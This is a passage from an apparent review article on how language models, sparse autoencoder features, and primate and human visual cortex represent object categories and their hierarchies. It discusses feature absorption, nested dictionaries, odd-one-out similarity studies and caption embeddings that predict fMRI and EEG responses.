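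They then calculated an absorption rate, the share of words for which a linear classifier identified the correct letter but the letter's main features were inactive and another feature carried the letter information. Absorption occurred in every sparse autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. With few active features, the letter features rarely responded to wrong words but missed many right ones. With many active features, the reverse was true. No single-feature detector matched a linear classifier that used the whole activation.

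Absorption does not explain every gap in a feature's coverage. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports some very sparse dictionaries in which the main features covered only 9 to 70% of a letter's words, and no other feature had absorbed the rest.

Most of these measurements concern spelling, not kinds of things. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) illustrates the principle with an "Asia" feature that is inactive for India. Bussmann and colleagues observed one case that is closer to a category of meaning. In a small model trained on children's stories, a dictionary of 300 features had one for female words, including names such as "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000 features, the corresponding feature was no longer active for "Lily", which had its own feature. The mechanism should apply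 equally to animals, but the letter tests can't show how often an "animal" feature misses dogs in a large model.

### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues tried to prevent absorption by training several dictionaries inside one another, like Russian matryoshka dolls. The smallest consists of the first 2,048 features, the next of the first 6,144, and so on up to 65,536. Each has to rebuild the activation without the features outside it, and training minimises the sum of their errors:

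|*x* − *x̂*(2,048)|² + |*x* − *x̂*(6,144)|² + … + |*x* − *x̂*(65,536)|².

Suppose the smallest dictionary contains "animal" but not "dog". If "animal" is inactive for a dog, this dictionary misses all of *a* + *b*, and the squared error is 2. If "animal" is active, the dictionary misses only *b*, and the error is 1. Leaving "animal" inactive for dogs therefore increases the reconstruction error by more than the small reduction in the sparsity penalty.

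On Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 active features, the results were:

| | Standard dictionary | Nested dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Nested dictionaries also had the best absorption scores in *SAEBench* (2025), a later set of standard tests. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), enlarging the dictionaries in those tests from about 4,000 to 65,000 features worsened absorption for every design except the nested one.

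*Feature Hedging* (2025) describes a distortion that comes with nesting dictionaries. A small dictionary can't represent every feature, so its features mix in parts of others that often occur with them. If many of the animals in the text are dogs, the best single direction for animals tilts towards dogs. Giving the small dictionaries more weight reduces absorption but increases this mixing.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six measures from SAEBench and found that two should not be used, partly because their scores fell as the dictionaries trained. Nested dictionaries had done well on both. The audit did not cover absorption, where the gap between 0.05 and 0.49 is large. But when dictionaries differed only by small changes to one design, their rankings on the different measures were almost unrelated, so the measures offer little help in deciding which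 version has the right features.

### Dictionaries with a tree built in

When a dictionary contains both general and specific features, researchers still have to work out which specific features belong under which general ones. A common rule is to treat one feature as the parent of another if the first is active almost whenever the second is. This rule misses true pairs under absorption, because the "animal" feature is inactive where the absorbing "dog" feature is active. It also accepts false pairs. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) found that the rule matched a parent feature for times, such as "today" and "morning", with a child that responded to "Republican" and "Democrat", because the parent was weakly active for those words and any activity counted.

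Cao and colleagues added a second condition, that the output vectors of both parent and child align with the direction a linear classifier learns for the child concept. They also designed an autoencoder in which a child can be active only if its assigned parent is. On GPT-2 small, this autoencoder had about as little absorption as nested dictionaries and produced more pairs that met both conditions, although some of its pairs still failed.

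An earlier design, from *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025), gives a general feature such as "dog" its own small set of features for breeds. Such designs may describe a model well, but they return a hierarchy because their designers built one in, just as hierarchical clustering always returns a tree. Evidence that the model itself has a hierarchy therefore has to come from whether the assigned pairs of general and specific features make sense.

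### Gaps in features and overlap in IT neurons

IT neurons also miss some members of the categories they prefer, but different neurons miss different members, so averaging 10 to 20 neurons with the same preference largely removes these exceptions. Averaging several "animal" features that all miss dogs would not fill the gap, which requires the "dog" feature.

The comparison is also uneven because an IT neuron is part of the brain's own code, while a sparse autoencoder feature comes from an attempt to unmix a model's code. The direct counterpart of an IT neuron is a neuron in the model. Longon and colleagues calculated that if one system has a separate unit for each feature and the other mixes *n* uncorrelated features equally in each unit, the best correlation between a unit in one and a unit in the other is 1/√*n*. With three features it is 0.58, even though both systems represent the same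 features.

Researchers tested the idea on pairs of small artificial networks, trained from different starting weights on data made from the same 64 features. With 16 or 32 neurons per network, the units of the two networks matched much better after a sparse autoencoder had unmixed both. With eight neurons, unmixing made the match worse, possibly because the two networks had learned few features in common. The researchers also report that sparse features from vision networks predicted human fMRI responses better than the networks' original neurons did. Only the networks had been unmixed in that comparison, so it doesn't show that the brain contains the same features.

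### Sparse components of visual cortex

Two studies applied a sparse decomposition to the brain itself, using fMRI responses from four people who had each viewed about 10,000 photographs. The method, non-negative matrix factorisation, approximates the response of voxel *v* to picture *i* as

Σ *R*(*i*, *k*) *W*(*k*, *v*),

where *R*(*i*, *k*) is the response of component *k* to the picture and *W*(*k*, *v*) is the component's weight in the voxel. Neither can be negative, so components add up and never cancel.

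van Dyck, Hebart and Dobs (2026), in *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex*, decomposed areas that respond most to faces, bodies and scenes. They found eight components in the face area that were consistent across people, 20 in the body area and 10 in the scene area. The face area had components for faces, but also for animals, food and text. The body area had separate ones for hands and arms. Even the voxels most selective for an area's preferred category combined several components. A voxel pools a great many neurons, though, so it could look mixed even if each neuron inside it responded to one thing.

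Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025), in *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks*, decomposed responses from the high-level ventral stream as a whole. The consistent components responded to scenes, faces, bodies, food and text. None covered animate things in general, although animacy is the widest division in the representational distances. This fits the scarcity of neurons in monkey IT that respond to animate things in general. But the method could also have missed a general component, because an "animate" component adds little if the face and body components already account for most animate pictures. An "animal" feature is redundant in the same way when every animal has its own feature.

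Marvi and colleagues also applied the same decomposition to image-recognition networks and compared the results with the brain. For each pair of pictures, they calculated how often both had the same strongest component across repeated runs of the decomposition, then correlated these values between network and brain. RSA and encoding models can't detect such agreement, because their results depend little on which units carry the information. For AlexNet, the new score was 0.19 in the ventral stream and about 0.05 in two other visual pathways, while RSA gave 0.35 and about 0.2. The ventral stream therefore shares more with the network than the overall pattern of distances between pictures. However, the method assigns each picture to only one component per run, so it compares flat groups rather than nested ones.

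Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, searched several vision models for the single feature that responded most like each voxel to the same photographs. The best match reached a similarity of 0.76, but the average was about 0.24, which corresponds to about 6% of a voxel's variance. With thousands of photographs, chance alone would give much lower values, so the matches are real, but noise in the scans and the very large number of features searched make their size hard to interpret. All of these comparisons used vision models, so they can't show whether a text-only model has features that match IT neurons.

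### What a fair comparison would hold constant

The relation between general and specific categories is present in the language model's activations regardless of the dictionary used to study them. Sakata and colleagues recovered parent categories without a sparse autoencoder, and found the information that affected the model's output in relatively few directions. It is much less certain whether a single feature stands for "animal", "mammal" or only "dog", because this changes with the dictionary's size, sparsity and design. A feature-level tree is convincing only if the same general features reappear across these settings and across repeated training runs. Van Dyck and colleagues took similar precautions with the brain data, choosing the number of components by cross-validation and combining 100 runs.

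A comparison with IT should treat both systems alike. Researchers could compare recorded neurons with the model's own neurons, or decompose both with the same method, number of components and level of sparsity. They should test both systems on the same objects, shown as pictures to the monkey and as words to the model. The number of candidates should be equal, since the best of 65,000 features is more likely to fit a category than the best of 674 neurons. The model's activations have no noise, so researchers would need to add noise to them or correct the neural scores for noise.

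Kiani's two ratios could then be used to score single units in both systems, with the items that activate a unit replacing the pictures under a node. An "animal" feature that doesn't respond to dogs and cats because narrower features represent them would have a low ratio 1, because it misses members of the category, but a high ratio 2, because it responds to little outside the category. An IT neuron with broad, overlapping responses would score low on both ratios. Scoring groups of 1, 10 and 20 units in both systems would show whether category information depends on pooling as much in the model as in IT.

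## Object concepts compared one by one: names, judgments and brain regions

A text-only language model can't process the pictures that Kiani's monkeys saw, but it can process the names of the objects in them. Researchers can then match the model's vector for each name to the brain response to the corresponding picture. No published study appears to have directly compared a category tree built from a language model's vectors with one built from IT responses to the same objects. Researchers have instead compared distances, predicted brain responses from a model's vectors, or asked models which objects are most alike.

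### Similarity in meaning and similarity in IT

Carlson, Simmons and colleagues (2014), in *The emergence of semantic meaning in the ventral temporal pathway*, tested whether objects whose names are close in meaning, such as "man" and "boy", evoke similar responses in IT. They measured closeness in meaning with people's ratings and five computed measures. The distances between responses in IT reflected both the ratings and measures derived from how people use words in ordinary text, but the distances in V1 did not.

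Edges and colours are a poor explanation for the result because V1 showed no match. More complex visible features could still explain it, since a man and a boy also look alike. Jozwik and colleagues could not separate the effects of categories and visible features in human IT. The man, boy and tomato example also crosses the widest division in the IT tree, so a system that separated only people and animals from everything else would get it right.

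Finer distinctions are a harder test for word vectors. Iordan, Giallanza and colleagues (2019), in *Context Matters*, asked people how similar ten animals were to one another, and did the same for ten vehicles. They then compared the ratings with distances between word vectors trained on different texts:

| Vectors | Correlation for animals | Correlation for vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Word2vec, all of English Wikipedia | 0.15 | 0.64 |
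| Word2vec, Wikipedia articles on nature | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Word2vec, Wikipedia articles on transport | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| BERT, an early language model | 0.42 | 0.67 |

The articles on nature contained about 70 million words, compared with 2 billion in all of Wikipedia. Iordan and colleagues think general text mixes too many contexts. For example, bears and bulls are both large animals, but the words "bear" and "bull" have very different meanings in writing about financial markets. Vectors from general text can therefore be a poor guide to which animals people find most alike, even though Nava and Wyart recovered broad category divisions from similar vectors.

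Word statistics do not always match responses in temporal cortex. *Experientially-grounded and distributional semantic vectors uncover dissociable representations of conceptual categories* compared brain responses to written words with two models of word meaning. One was GloVe, a set of word vectors computed from co-occurrence, and the other was based on sensory and motor experience. In posterior temporal cortex, only the experience-based model matched the distances between responses to different words. GloVe's correlations were sometimes negative for object words. Because the participants read words, this result doesn't contradict what Carlson and colleagues found with pictures.

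### Data for comparing the trees

*Structural Similarities between Brain and Linguistic Data Provide Evidence of Semantic Relations* describes a study by Huth and others that mapped 1,705 WordNet categories onto the fMRI responses of people watching videos. Responses to some categories were localised, while others were spread widely over the cortex. The mapping shows where the brain responds to a category, but not whether the distances in IT follow the WordNet tree.

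Suitable data for a direct comparison now exist. Many recent studies use THINGS, a database of 1,854 everyday objects with pictures, names and definitions. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* describes recordings from V1, V4 and IT in two macaques that viewed 12 pictures of every THINGS object. *The illusory simplicity of the feedforward pass* (2026) used monkey recordings for 100 THINGS categories, arranged from broad to specific, but compared them with an image-recognition network rather than a language model. With either data set, a researcher could average the responses to each object's pictures, build a tree from the averages and compare it with a tree built from a language model's vectors for the same objects.

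### Brain responses predicted from definitions

The closest test so far used human fMRI and definitions of objects, which avoid the ambiguity of names such as "bat". In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B, a text-only model from Meta, 24 examples, each with a definition, an arrow and the defined word. They then added a new definition and an arrow, and recorded the activation at that arrow, which the model uses to predict the missing word. The model produced the right word about 89% of the time.

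The fMRI data came from three people who had viewed pictures of 720 THINGS objects. Xu and colleagues averaged the responses to each object and fitted an encoding model to predict them from the activations. The model also predicted responses to objects left out of the fitting, particularly in areas selective for faces, bodies and scenes. The activations explained considerably more variance than FastText, a set of fixed word vectors, and FastText explained little that the activations did not.

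The activations even predicted some responses in V1. Objects of the same kind often have similar shapes, so a vector that identifies an object's kind also carries information about its likely outline. As with any encoding model, predicting the responses in visual cortex doesn't show that the distances between the activations match the distances between those responses.

A study can test whether object names help explain brain responses beyond a picture's appearance only if it also models that appearance. Rong, Gifford and colleagues (2025) did this in *The time course of visuo-semantic representations in the human brain*, where they predicted the EEG of ten people who had viewed thousands of object pictures. Adding a language model's vectors for the category names to an image-recognition network improved the predictions, but less than adding vectors for full written descriptions did. The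 names therefore carry some information about brain responses that this network lacks.

### Choosing the odd one out

Researchers can also study a model's object concepts by asking it to compare objects. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave models three THINGS objects at a time and asked which was the odd one out. ChatGPT-3.5 received each object's name and definition, while Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, a multimodal model, received pictures. More than 12,000 people had already made such choices from pictures.

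The 1,854 objects form about 1.06 billion possible triplets. Each model judged the 4.7 million that people had judged, or about 0.44% of the total. To fill in the rest, the researchers used a method called sparse positive similarity embedding, which gives each object a vector of weights that can't be negative. If *x*(*i*) is the vector of object *i*, the predicted probability that *i* and *j* are the similar pair, leaving *k* as the odd one out, is

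exp(*x*(*i*) · *x*(*j*)) / [exp(*x*(*i*) · *x*(*j*)) + exp(*x*(*i*) · *x*(*k*)) + exp(*x*(*j*) · *x*(*k*))].

Training adjusts the weights to make the observed choices more probable. As in a sparse autoencoder, a penalty keeps most weights at or near zero.

Take an invented triplet of a cow, a lion and a tractor, with only two dimensions:

| | Animal | Farm |
|---|---|---|
| Cow | 1.5 | 1 |
| Lion | 1 | 0 |
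| Tractor | 0 | 1 |

The dot product is 1.5 for the cow and the lion, 1 for the cow and the tractor, and 0 for the lion and the tractor. The formula gives a 55% chance that the tractor is the odd one out, 33% for the lion and 12% for the cow. If the model chooses the tractor, training increases the weights that the cow and the lion share. If it chooses the lion, training strengthens the farm dimension. The third object therefore determines which properties matter. With a zebra in place of the tractor, the cow might be the odd one out because it lives on a farm.

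Random triplets provide little information about the lower levels of a category tree. If animals make up a tenth of the objects, only about one triplet in a thousand contains three animals, which leaves about 4,700 of the 4.7 million triplets for comparing some 17,000 pairs of animals. A triplet with two animals and a tool mostly tests the broader division between animals and tools.

### Text-only and multimodal results

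Du and colleagues kept 66 dimensions for each model because earlier work had found 66 in the human choices. They tested how well these dimensions predicted each system's own choices on new triplets, where guessing would be right 33% of the time. They also assigned each of 1,112 objects to whichever of 18 categories, such as animals, tools or furniture, had the closest average vector.

| | ChatGPT-3.5 (text) | Gemini (pictures) | People (pictures) |
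|---|---|---|---|
| Own choices predicted | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Best possible, given inconsistent answers | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Objects in the correct category | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |
| Dimensions that closely match a human one | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 | – |

The text-only model was better than the multimodal one at separating the 18 categories, so it didn't need pictures to group everyday objects much as people do. But the 18 categories are all at one level, so accuracy on them doesn't show whether they nest within wider ones. A map of the vectors did show the wider divisions between animate and inanimate things and between natural and man-made ones.

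The multimodal model's dimensions were closer to the human ones than the text-only model's were. People's choices produced dimensions for red, white, black and several shapes. The text-only model had none of these. In one case, people chose by the colour red, while the text-only model chose by whether the objects were protective. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap across about 4,400 concepts.

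The text-only model had dimensions for narrower categories instead of colours and shapes. It separated wild animals from livestock and fruit from vegetables, while the human dimensions were often broader. This resembles feature splitting in sparse autoencoders. The penalties were similar for people and models, so they probably don't explain the difference. A model that doesn't use colour may have more of its 66 dimensions left for categories.

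Gemini and ChatGPT-3.5 differed in much more than whether they had learned from images, so Du's study does not show that such learning makes a model's concepts more human. Gemini also saw the pictures during the test, as people did, while ChatGPT-3.5 received only words. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, gave 77 open models a similar task with the names of 128 THINGS objects. Models that had also trained on images matched people no better than text-only ones did. Gemini's advantage in Du's study may therefore come from seeing the objects during the test.

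### The match with face, body and scene regions

For the comparison with the brain, Du and colleagues used fMRI responses from four people who had viewed photographs of natural scenes, which often contain several objects. Neither model had judged these scenes, so the researchers had to estimate where each one would fall on the 66 dimensions. They trained a regression to predict the THINGS objects' positions on these dimensions from the image and text features of CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. They then applied the regression to the scenes.

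The multimodal dimensions matched the distances between responses better than the text-only ones did, particularly in areas selective for faces, bodies and scenes. Across the cortex, the text-only dimensions reached about 60% of the RSA score of the human dimensions, and the multimodal ones about 85%. With encoding models, the text-only dimensions reached 90% and the multimodal ones nearly 100%.

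The researchers used CLIP for all three sets of dimensions, so even the text-only result depends on a network that processes images and is not a clean test of what a model can learn from text alone. The shared use of CLIP may also explain why the gap nearly disappeared with encoding models, which can reweight each set's dimensions to recover the CLIP information they have in common. The test of Llama 3 by Xu and colleagues is better evidence about text, because no image network contributed to its vectors.

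### Choices and activations

The similarities implied by a model's answers may differ from those between its activations. Du and colleagues checked this with Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller text-only model whose activations are open to inspection. They collected its choices for every triplet of 48 objects and compared the resulting similarities with those between its activations. The correlation was 0.55, so the choices are only a rough guide to the activations. Both matched human similarities about equally well, with correlations of 0.51 for the choices and 0.49 for the activations.

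The gap between a model's answers and its activations can be much larger in small models. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 language models on a task in which people had chosen which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. It compared the majority's choice with the model's answer and with the distances between the model's activations, using the layer that agreed best with people. For Llama 3.2 1B, the activations agreed with people on 80% of the triplets, but the answers agreed on only 48%, which is about chance. For Llama 3.1 8B, both figures were 82%. Its answers and activations could still differ on individual triplets, and the correlation of 0.55 in Du's test suggests that they often do.

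People also don't always choose by category. When asked whether "rat" or "meow" is closer to "cat", most people chose "meow". In every model trained only to predict text, the activations for "cat" were closer to those for "rat", the other animal, so a model can disagree with people and have a clearer category structure.

The wording of the question also matters. Du and colleagues suggest that a prompt that mentions colour, for example, could bring a model's choices closer to people's. Studdiford and colleagues found that the strongest predictor of a match with people was whether developers had trained the model to follow instructions. Linhardt and colleagues found that such training also brought the activations of several models closer to human judgments. More capable models don't always match people better. Some open models matched people better than GPT-5.4 did, although GPT-5.4 does better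 on standard tests.

### Human judgments differ from IT

A match with human choices would not establish a match with IT either, because Mur and colleagues found that people's similarity judgments differ from IT. The THINGS results suggest where language models might differ from IT in the same ways. On a map of the Llama 3 activations, human body parts were closer to man-made objects than other animals were, as they tend to be in people's judgments. In monkey IT, hands belong to the animate branch. Processed food was close to natural and animate things on the map, whereas even fruit and vegetables grouped with man-made objects in human IT. A two-dimensional map can distort distances, so a test on the full vectors is needed to confirm these differences.

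Studdiford and colleagues also measured how closely language models matched people within each category. The match was closer for furniture and containers than for animals and food. Language models therefore match people best on some of the objects that form the weakest groups in monkey IT.

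## Predicting human visual cortex from written captions

People rarely see one object by itself. A caption can describe a whole scene, such as a street with a cyclist, a bus and two dogs, in a form that a text-only language model can process. Researchers therefore give a language model a caption for each photograph that people have viewed in a scanner. They then test whether the model's vectors for the captions, called caption embeddings, match or predict the brain responses. This method tests whether photographs with similar descriptions evoke similar responses. It doesn't test whether the model can recognise anything, because the model receives only captions written by people who saw the photographs.

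### Eight people and 73,000 photographs

Most of this work uses the Natural Scenes Dataset, which contains fMRI recordings from eight people who each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 colour photographs over 30 to 40 sessions. Each photograph appeared for three seconds, up to three times in all, and the viewers' only task was to say whether they had seen it before. The photographs come from COCO, a Microsoft collection in which five people wrote a short caption for each picture. COCO also records which of 80 kinds of object, such as dogs, buses and forks, each picture contains.

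In *High-level visual representations in the human brain*, Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025) embedded these captions with MPNet, a text-only model that produces one vector for a whole sentence. They averaged the vectors of each photograph's five captions into a single vector of 768 numbers.

For RSA, a table of distances among 10,000 photographs would have about 50 million entries, so the researchers drew 100 photographs at random and compared the 4,950 distances among them in the brain with those in the model. They repeated this with new photographs until they had used all 10,000, then averaged the correlations. They corrected the scores for whole regions with a noise ceiling. The caption embeddings matched responses in high-level visual areas in the ventral, lateral and parietal parts of the visual system.

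An encoding model gave a similar map. On 515 photographs not used to fit it, the model predicted voxel responses in all the visual regions nearly as well as the average response of the other seven people did.

The encoding model can also predict the response to a sentence that isn't a caption for any photograph. Doerig and colleagues wrote five sentences about people, such as "Some children playing", and five about places, such as "Houses along a street". The predicted responses to the two sets differed in the areas known to prefer faces and bodies and in those that prefer places. With sentences about food, the predictions identified the areas that respond to food. A text-only model's vectors therefore contain enough information to predict the preferences of these areas, but predicting such broad contrasts doesn't require finer categories.

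### Object labels, nouns and single words

A caption names the main objects in a photograph, so a plain list of those objects might predict the brain just as well. Doerig and colleagues tested this by replacing the captions with simpler descriptions. They compared the results in early visual cortex and in the ventral, lateral and parietal regions, using representational similarity analysis (RSA) so that longer vectors would have no unfair advantage.

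| Description of each photograph | Match with the brain, compared with full captions |
|---|---|
| COCO categories, coded as 1 if present and 0 if not | Worse in all four regions |
| Category names, as averaged word vectors | Worse in all four |
| Category names, embedded together by MPNet | Worse in all four |
| Nouns from the captions | Worse, except in early visual cortex |
| Verbs from the captions | Worse in all four |
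| Every caption word embedded separately, then averaged | Worse in all four |
| Caption words in scrambled order | About the same |

Comparing full captions with nouns is a stricter test than comparing them with category labels, because the nouns also name places and other things that COCO's 80 categories omit. Full captions still did better than the nouns in the three higher regions.

The benefit doesn't come from grammar. MPNet's vectors for scrambled captions correlated at 0.91 with those for the originals, so word order has little effect on the vectors. COCO captions are also simple enough that readers can guess the meaning of a scrambled one such as "road a dirt car driving is a on".

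Some of the captions' advantage may come from how the comparison was set up. Averaging separate words gives "a" and "on" as much weight as "dog". MPNet's developers had tuned it on COCO captions, among other texts, so that different descriptions of the same photograph would have similar vectors. It therefore handles full captions better than lists of nouns. Several other sentence models performed about as well as MPNet, but they may have had similar tuning.

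*Semantic scene descriptions as an objective of human vision* (Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the study, used a different sentence model, from Google, and also found that captions predicted activity in visual cortex better than category labels did. The captions did better even in early visual areas, which the researchers attributed to meaning fed back from higher regions. A simpler possible explanation is that photographs with similar descriptions often look alike. Most beach scenes, for example, have a horizon and a band of blue.

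Captions preserve much of what people notice about a scene. Simkova, Doerig and colleagues (2025), in *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, asked 63 people to arrange 100 of the photographs by similarity and, in another session, to arrange captions of the same photographs. The average distances from the two tasks correlated at 0.781. When fitted to the brain data, both sets of judgments also predicted distances between brain responses in much the same visual regions, with peak correlations of 0.363 for photographs and 0.353 for captions. Judgments from people who had seen only the captions gave similar results, so the agreement wasn't only due to people remembering the photographs.

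### Captions recovered from brain activity

Doerig and colleagues also predicted in the opposite direction, fitting a linear map from visual cortex responses to the 768 numbers of the caption embedding. For each held-out photograph, they used the map to predict an embedding from the brain response, then searched 3.1 million captions from another collection for the one with the most similar embedding.

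The captions retrieved with the linear decoder often described the photograph accurately, and they were not simply the closest captions from its training data. Accuracy fell when embeddings of the category names replaced those of full captions. However, accurate decoding with a linear decoder doesn't show that scenes with similar meanings form groups in visual cortex.

The memory task is another concern, because participants may have silently described the photographs to themselves to help remember thousands of them. Doerig and colleagues accept that this could have improved the match with captions. Settling the question would require an equally large data set collected with a task that doesn't encourage people to use words.

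### Vision networks trained on captions

A caption leaves out much of what a photograph shows, such as the exact position of each object. Doerig and colleagues therefore trained image networks to produce the caption embedding from the photograph. For comparison, they trained identical networks, with the same images and starting weights, to produce the list of COCO categories in the photograph. They trained ten copies of each network on about 48,000 photographs, none of which the people in the scanner had seen.

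The caption-trained networks matched the distances in higher visual areas better than the category-trained networks. They also outperformed the caption embeddings they had learned to produce, which suggests that these areas retain visual details that captions omit.

The researchers then applied a linear readout to the caption-trained and category-trained networks. It recovered object categories about equally well from both, but it recovered caption embeddings better from the caption-trained networks. The caption-trained networks had therefore learned information beyond the object categories, as well as the categories themselves.

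They also outperformed all 13 other vision networks in the ventral region and nearly all of them in the lateral and parietal regions, although many of the others had trained on over a million images. Image counts alone overstate the difference in training data, because MPNet had already learned from a very large amount of text.

### Six kinds of caption and five text models

Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, tested whether the result depends on who writes the captions and which model embeds them. They used the 906 photographs that all eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset had viewed at least once, and measured responses in areas selective for faces, bodies or places.

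Each photograph had one human caption from COCO and one caption from each of five models that can process images. The human captions averaged 11 words. Two of the models wrote captions of about that length, and the other three averaged 28 to 37 words and mentioned more colours, materials and background objects. Five text-only models then embedded every caption. BERT was trained to fill in missing words, and GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 were trained to predict the next word. Qwen3 Embedding and KaLM Embedding are text embedders, which had further training on tasks such as judging whether two texts mean the same thing.

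With captions embedded by Qwen3 Embedding, the estimated correlations were:

| Areas that prefer | Encoding, human captions | Encoding, best machine captions | RSA, human captions | RSA, best machine captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bodies | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Faces | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Places | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.14 | No improvement |

The encoding and RSA columns are on different scales. An encoding score of 0.34 means the predictions account for about 12% of the variation in a typical voxel's response to new photographs, with no correction for noise. This score is slightly inflated because the researchers used the best layer for each voxel. In RSA, even after correction for noise, the embeddings accounted for less than half of the variance that a model could explain.

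Encoding models predicted the place areas about as well as the body areas, but noise-corrected RSA scores were clearly lower for the place areas. Information relevant to place areas therefore seems to contribute less to the distances between caption embeddings.

Machine-written captions usually predicted brain activity better than human ones. Length and detail may be part of the reason, but even one of the models that wrote short captions did slightly better than people. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that fluency also matters, since the human captions came from online workers who may have been tired or in a hurry. However, they used one human caption per photograph, whereas Doerig and colleagues had averaged five. When Bavaresco and colleagues averaged all five, human captions predicted brain activity about as well as a single machine-written one.

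The choice of text model had a more consistent effect than the choice of caption. The two text embedders matched both brain responses and people's similarity judgments of 100 photographs better than BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 did. Some captions matched the similarity judgments better than any of the image networks did. For brain responses, the best captions were slightly worse than the image networks in encoding and about equal to them in RSA. Mur and colleagues had found that human judgments contain divisions that are weak in IT, which may be why text does especially well on the judgments.

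Encoding scores and the match with face and body areas peaked in the middle to late layers of the text embedders, just after a point where the embeddings varied along many independent dimensions. Earlier research had linked this point to the appearance of grammar and meaning. The RSA match with place areas stayed low until the last layers. A study that uses only one layer could therefore conclude that captions match body areas but not place areas, or the reverse.

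### People and animals in lateral cortex

Next-word predictors did much worse than text embedders in another study of the same brain data. In *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization*, Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla (2026) compared 180 regions in each half of the cortex with 14 next-word predictors, which were given the COCO captions, and 17 vision models. The language models matched mainly a lateral occipitotemporal region, where they did better than the vision models. Their RSA scores were close to zero or negative in early visual cortex and in a ventral region that responds to scenes.

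A negative score means that photographs far apart in the model tend to be close together in the brain. The researchers attribute the difference from Doerig and colleagues' results to training, because sentence models, unlike next-word predictors, learn to place similar descriptions close together. Whether language models match the ventral stream therefore depends on the kind of language model and the part of the stream.

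The match in the lateral region was already present in the first layer of the language models. Across models, its strength in that layer had a correlation of 0.97 with its strength in later layers. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla conclude that the match depends mostly on which concepts a caption mentions (a "bag of concepts") rather than on sentence structure. This fits the finding that scrambling captions makes little difference, but it is harder to reconcile with the advantage of full captions over averaged words. Sentence models may combine words in a way that next-word predictors do not.

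The researchers also looked for the dimension that best explained what the eight people's responses had in common. In the lateral region, this dimension separated photographs with people or animals from all others. Removing it reduced the agreement between the eight people's responses by 30% there, compared with 8% in early visual cortex and 4% in the ventral scene region. The agreement also fell sharply when the researchers used only photographs without people or animals.

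A single division between animate and inanimate content could therefore produce much of the match between language models and lateral cortex. The analysis doesn't prove this, because the researchers removed the animate-inanimate dimension from the agreement between people, not from the match with the models. About 65% of the photographs contained people or animals, so the result also can't be separated from responses to faces and bodies. The lateral region no longer stood out in the THINGS fMRI data, which used pictures of single objects.

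*Language model prediction of visual cortex responses to dynamic social scenes* reports a similar difference between regions for moving scenes. Language and vision models predicted ventral responses to three-second clips of social actions about equally well, but language models predicted lateral responses better than vision models did.

### A language model's contribution comes late

An fMRI scan can't show whether the information in a caption matches the first response to a photograph or later thoughts about it. EEG can separate the two. Rong and colleagues, whose EEG study also tested category names, combined an image-recognition network with a language model's embeddings of descriptions that another AI model had written. If *X* is the image network's vector for a picture and *Y* the embedding of its description, the combined vector is

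[(1 − *α*)*X*, *αY*],

where the two parts stand side by side and *α* sets the weight of the language part. The researchers chose *α* separately for every person, electrode and moment. They fitted the encoding models on about 16,500 pictures and tested them on 200 pictures of objects from other categories.

| Vectors used | Time of best prediction |
|---|---|
| Image network alone | 110 ms |
| Language model alone | 365 ms |
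| What the image network adds to the language model | 90 ms |
| What the language model adds to the image network | 365 ms |

The combined vectors predicted the EEG better than either part alone. Descriptions assigned to the wrong pictures gave no improvement, so the gain depended on the content of the descriptions, not just on having more numbers to fit. Nouns and adjectives from the descriptions each helped on their own, but verbs did not, perhaps because most pictures showed a single object.

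The language model's contribution also had an earlier, smaller peak at about 200 milliseconds over the temporal cortex, which is still later than the peaks for animacy and for faces versus bodies in the EEG experiments with isolated pictures. Much of what a text model adds may therefore reflect knowledge that the brain retrieves after recognising an object. Text models could still represent the early categories, because the image network probably represents them too, and this analysis counts only what the image network can't predict as the language model's contribution.

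### A list of categories or a tree

The controls show that captions contain more than a list of objects, but the additional information could be the setting, the action or the number of people rather than a category tree. To test for a tree, a researcher would have to compare a flat list of objects with one that also includes broader categories.

Take four photographs that show a dog, a cat, a pigeon and a bus. A flat list gives each photograph a 1 for its own category and 0 for the others. A nested list for the dog would also contain a 1 for "mammal" and "animal", while the pigeon would have "bird" and "animal", and the bus "vehicle" and "artefact". The cosine distances from the dog are then:

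| Compared with the dog | Flat list | Nested list |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pigeon | 1 | 0.67 |
| Bus | 1 | 1 |

If the nested list matched the brain better than the flat list, the wider categories would be contributing to the match. Doerig and colleagues did not run this comparison. Their closest control compared the flat list with MPNet's embedding of the category names, since a language model places "dog" nearer to "cat" than to "bus". The embedded names did better in early visual cortex and the ventral and parietal regions, but not significantly better in the lateral region.

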